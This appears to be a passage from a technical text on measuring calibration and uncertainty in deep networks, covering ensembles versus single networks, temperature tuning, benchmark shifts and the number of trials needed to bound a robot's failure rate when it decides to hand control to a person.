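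Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology. With $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions in group $m$, the corrected estimate of the squared calibration error is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

The second term estimates how much of the gap is due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate was closer to the true value, especially with few examples or many groups. The correction does not address errors that cancel out within a group. The suggested remedy is to replace each confidence with its group's average, so that the network outputs a limited number of values and no variation within a group can hide errors. A trigger would lose little from this if a group boundary lies at its threshold.

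Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that most networks are very confident, so one or two confidence groups often contain most of the predictions and largely determine the calibration error. Predictions near a threshold such as 0.80 may then have very little effect on it.

They also compared two ways of recalibrating an ImageNet classifier. Both replace a confidence with the accuracy observed at similar confidences on held-out images, but one pools all the classes and the other treats each class separately. Which one looks better depends on whether the measure of calibration error also separates the classes:

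| Measure | No correction | Classes pooled | Classes separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual calibration error | 6.7% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| Calibration error by class | 22.4% | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The class-by-class correction performs worse than no correction on the usual measure but best of all the options on the other. The second measure is more relevant to a robot for which mistakes about pedestrians matter much more than mistakes about traffic cones.

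### Low confidence everywhere

A model can look well calibrated under shift just by having low confidence everywhere, because a model that always states its average success rate has a calibration error of zero. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, accuracy fell from 88% to 61% when the lighting changed. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 0.61 would have a calibration error of 27 percentage points on familiar inputs and zero after the change. It would rank first in a study that reported only the shifted results, although its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide when to hand over.

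Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks with two penalties on high confidence at once. Without later correction, these networks had the lowest calibration error on seven of eight tasks with real shifts, but they were sometimes less well calibrated on images like their training data. Once the researchers corrected the confidences after training, no training method consistently beat the standard one.

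### Comparing methods at different temperatures

A method can also rank badly only because nobody adjusted its temperature. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature. In one of their ImageNet experiments, giving each member of an ensemble a differently cropped copy of the image made the ensemble's log-likelihood worse before temperature scaling but better after it.

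With the best temperatures, ordinary single networks mostly matched variational inference, dropout and a Laplace approximation on three of the network designs tested. If the temperature isn't tuned, an improvement can appear to come from a Bayesian method when tuning that one number would have produced it. Deep ensembles still performed best at any given number of forward passes, and many methods that averaged dozens of passes did no better than an ensemble of a few networks.

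Ashukha and colleagues used only images similar to the training data. Under shift, finding the best temperature requires labels from the new setting, which a robot doesn't have. A fair comparison therefore fits each method's temperature on data similar to the training data and then keeps it fixed. Lehmann and colleagues did this for satellite images because engineers have clean data at that stage.

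Scores for how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones have a different problem, because each network makes its own mistakes. Suppose one network gets only five very deceptive images wrong, and another gets the same five wrong plus 20 to which it assigns low confidence. The second network can score higher despite being less accurate, because most of its errors are easy to flag. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that such scores are not comparable between networks, and recommend rejecting the same number of inputs for every network and comparing accuracy on the rest. Their conclusion weakens Postels and colleagues' comparison of error detection. Scores for detecting unknown classes don't have this problem, since every network separates the same two sets of images.

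### Whether ensembling causes the improvement

Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, and better accuracy can reduce calibration error by itself. If a network's average confidence under shift is 85% and its accuracy is 60%, it is overconfident by 25 points. Raising accuracy to 65% cuts the gap to 20 points even if confidence stays the same.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement among the members adds anything that a better single network would lack. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class gets all the probability. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar p$, this splits exactly into

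$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert p_m-\bar p\rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

For example, if two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the first of two classes, their individual uncertainties average 0.34 and their disagreement is 0.08, which add up to the ensemble's uncertainty of 0.42.

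As expected, the ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images. But they disagreed almost equally on familiar and shifted images for which their own uncertainty was the same. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The higher disagreement under shift therefore came with higher uncertainty in the individual networks and was not a separate sign that an image was unfamiliar.

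The researchers then compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with a single wider network. The two had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on new photographs collected in the same way. They also improved on the original network for mostly the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs. Measuring both improvements against the same original network could inflate these correlations. However, they were about as high as the researchers would expect between two equally good ensembles, so the gains did not appear to be specific to ensembling.

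Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images largely predicted accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. Expected calibration error on familiar images barely predicted the same error on shifted ones, so they used a squared version, for which the two were related. By that measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on familiar images.

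Ovadia and colleagues had tested the same explanation in 2019 by doubling the number of filters in their networks. The larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, which suggested that the ensemble's size did not explain its advantage. The two results are compatible because the doubled networks never matched the ensemble's accuracy under shift, whereas Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that did. Widening a network may not be enough to match an ensemble, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to do so is not always straightforward.

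Some theory supports them. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied simplified networks in which the hidden units are random and fixed, and only the last layer is trained. When each network has more hidden units than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The spread of the members' predictions measures how far a typical member is from that wide network. A small spread therefore means that a wider network would make similar predictions, not that the training data cover the input. This would apply to the five networks in the earlier icy floor example, which agreed on the wrong stopping distance. Real networks also have trained hidden units, and in Dern and colleagues' experiments they followed the pattern less closely.

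*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging over a posterior whose prior was learned from the data. This interpretation doesn't change ensembles' measured calibration.

In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) compared ensembles of two networks with larger single networks on ImageNet and found that ensembles gave more reliable gains on unfamiliar data. They also reduced computation by running the second network only when the first one's uncertainty was close to the threshold for rejecting an input. At a 5% error rate, one such pair accepted about as many familiar images as a larger network, with less than 30% of the computation. They tested which predictions to reject, so their results support using ensembles to trigger rejection but don't show that disagreement between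 networks improves calibration.

Many comparisons still leave out a larger single network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested four methods with the same 18-layer design. On the most strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the single network was right 56% of the time with a calibration error of 32%, and the deep ensemble was the best of the four on both measures. This confirms that an ensemble beats one of its members, but it doesn't show whether a better single network would do as well.

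### From chosen shifts to a new one

One shift with bad results is enough to refute a claim that a method stays calibrated, but good results on every shift in a benchmark don't establish that it will work on the next one. The 16 corruption types in the 2019 study are not a random sample of what cameras encounter, so the median over them describes only that list. Adding three more kinds of blur would change the median even if the method and the conditions cameras encounter stayed the same.

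Roschewitz and colleagues found that one benchmark result did not carry over to their eight real tasks. A correction published in 2024, which uses the texture photographs mentioned earlier, had produced the best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. On the real tasks, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same photographs, so the benefit seems to have come from the extra photographs. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an input is from familiar examples, helped considerably with mammograms from new scanners but made some corrections worse on tissue with new stains.

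Benchmark results can also depend on information that an engineer lacks. A researcher with labelled test images can find the threshold at which 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong, even after a shift. Xia and Bouganis note that nobody can set a threshold this way without data from the new setting. An engineer can set one that accepts 80% of familiar inputs, but this does not limit the error rate after a shift.

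### Separate images and robot runs

A robot's predictions affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's answer to one test image has no effect on the next image. If the robot turns slightly too far, its next camera image comes from a position that may be missing from its training data, so its next prediction may be worse. Suppose the robot's policy makes mistakes on 1% of images while it is on course and 20% once it has drifted. A test on recordings of an expert who never drifts would measure an error rate of 1%.

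The trigger also affects which inputs the robot encounters. With a low threshold, the robot continues into situations that a stricter trigger would have prevented, so recordings made with one threshold may not show how another would perform.

Error rates for single images are also a poor guide to error rates for whole runs. At ten images per second, a ten-minute run contains 6,000 images, so a trigger that raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of images would average six false alarms per run. If the alarms were independent, 99.8% of runs would have at least one. Real alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring images are similar, so fewer runs would be interrupted, but the rate per image isn't enough to calculate how many.

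### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 470, and for a limit of 0.1% it takes about 3,000 clean trials. Fifty successes in 50 trials would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

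These numbers apply to each condition separately, because 300 trials without a failure on dry floors are not evidence about wet floors. At two minutes per trial, one condition takes ten hours. Testing a robot under all 80 combinations of corruption and strength from the 2019 study would take 24,000 trials, or 800 hours. Simulation makes this many trials practical, but the engineer needs evidence that the simulation resembles the real robot.

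Measuring how many failures a trigger misses takes even more trials, because only trials in which the robot would fail count. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of failures, the trigger has to catch all of about 60 failures. If the robot fails in one trial out of ten, collecting that many failures takes about 600 trials.

Camera images from one run are not independent, as the earlier example of a rainy trip showed, so counting images instead of runs can make the upper bound on the error rate far too low. If ten runs of 300 images each produce no errors, the formula puts the error rate below 0.1% when all 3,000 images are treated as independent. In the extreme case where each run is either entirely good or entirely bad, there are only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26%. We can't tell from error-free runs how strongly their images depend on one another, so the cautious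 choice is to count runs. Even separate runs are not independent trials of a condition such as "new buildings" if they all took place in one building.

### What a test of a trigger should report

A useful test fixes the threshold before it starts, using familiar data, and includes some shifts that nobody used during design. It also lets the robot carry on after an alarm where this is safe, in simulation or with a person ready to step in, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the handover was necessary. The results for each condition might look like this (the figures are invented, and the losses are again 4 for a failure that isn't prevented and 1 for an unnecessary handover):

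| | Dry floors | Wet floors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 300 | 300 |
| Runs that fail if nobody takes over | 15 | 90 |
| Failures caught early enough for the fallback to work | 12 | 60 |
| Successful runs interrupted | 15 of 285 | 42 of 210 |
| Failure rate when the trigger lets the robot carry on | 1.1% | 15.2% |
| 95% upper bound on that rate | 2.8% | 20% |
| Total loss with the trigger | 27 | 162 |
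| Total loss if the robot never hands over | 60 | 360 |
| Total loss if the robot always hands over | 285 | 210 |

On both dry and wet floors, the trigger does better than never handing over or always handing over. But if the designer can accept a failure rate of at most 5%, the robot should not work on wet floors with this trigger, whatever its calibration error. Pooling the two conditions would give a failure rate of 7%, which is far above the actual rate on dry floors and far below the rate on wet ones.
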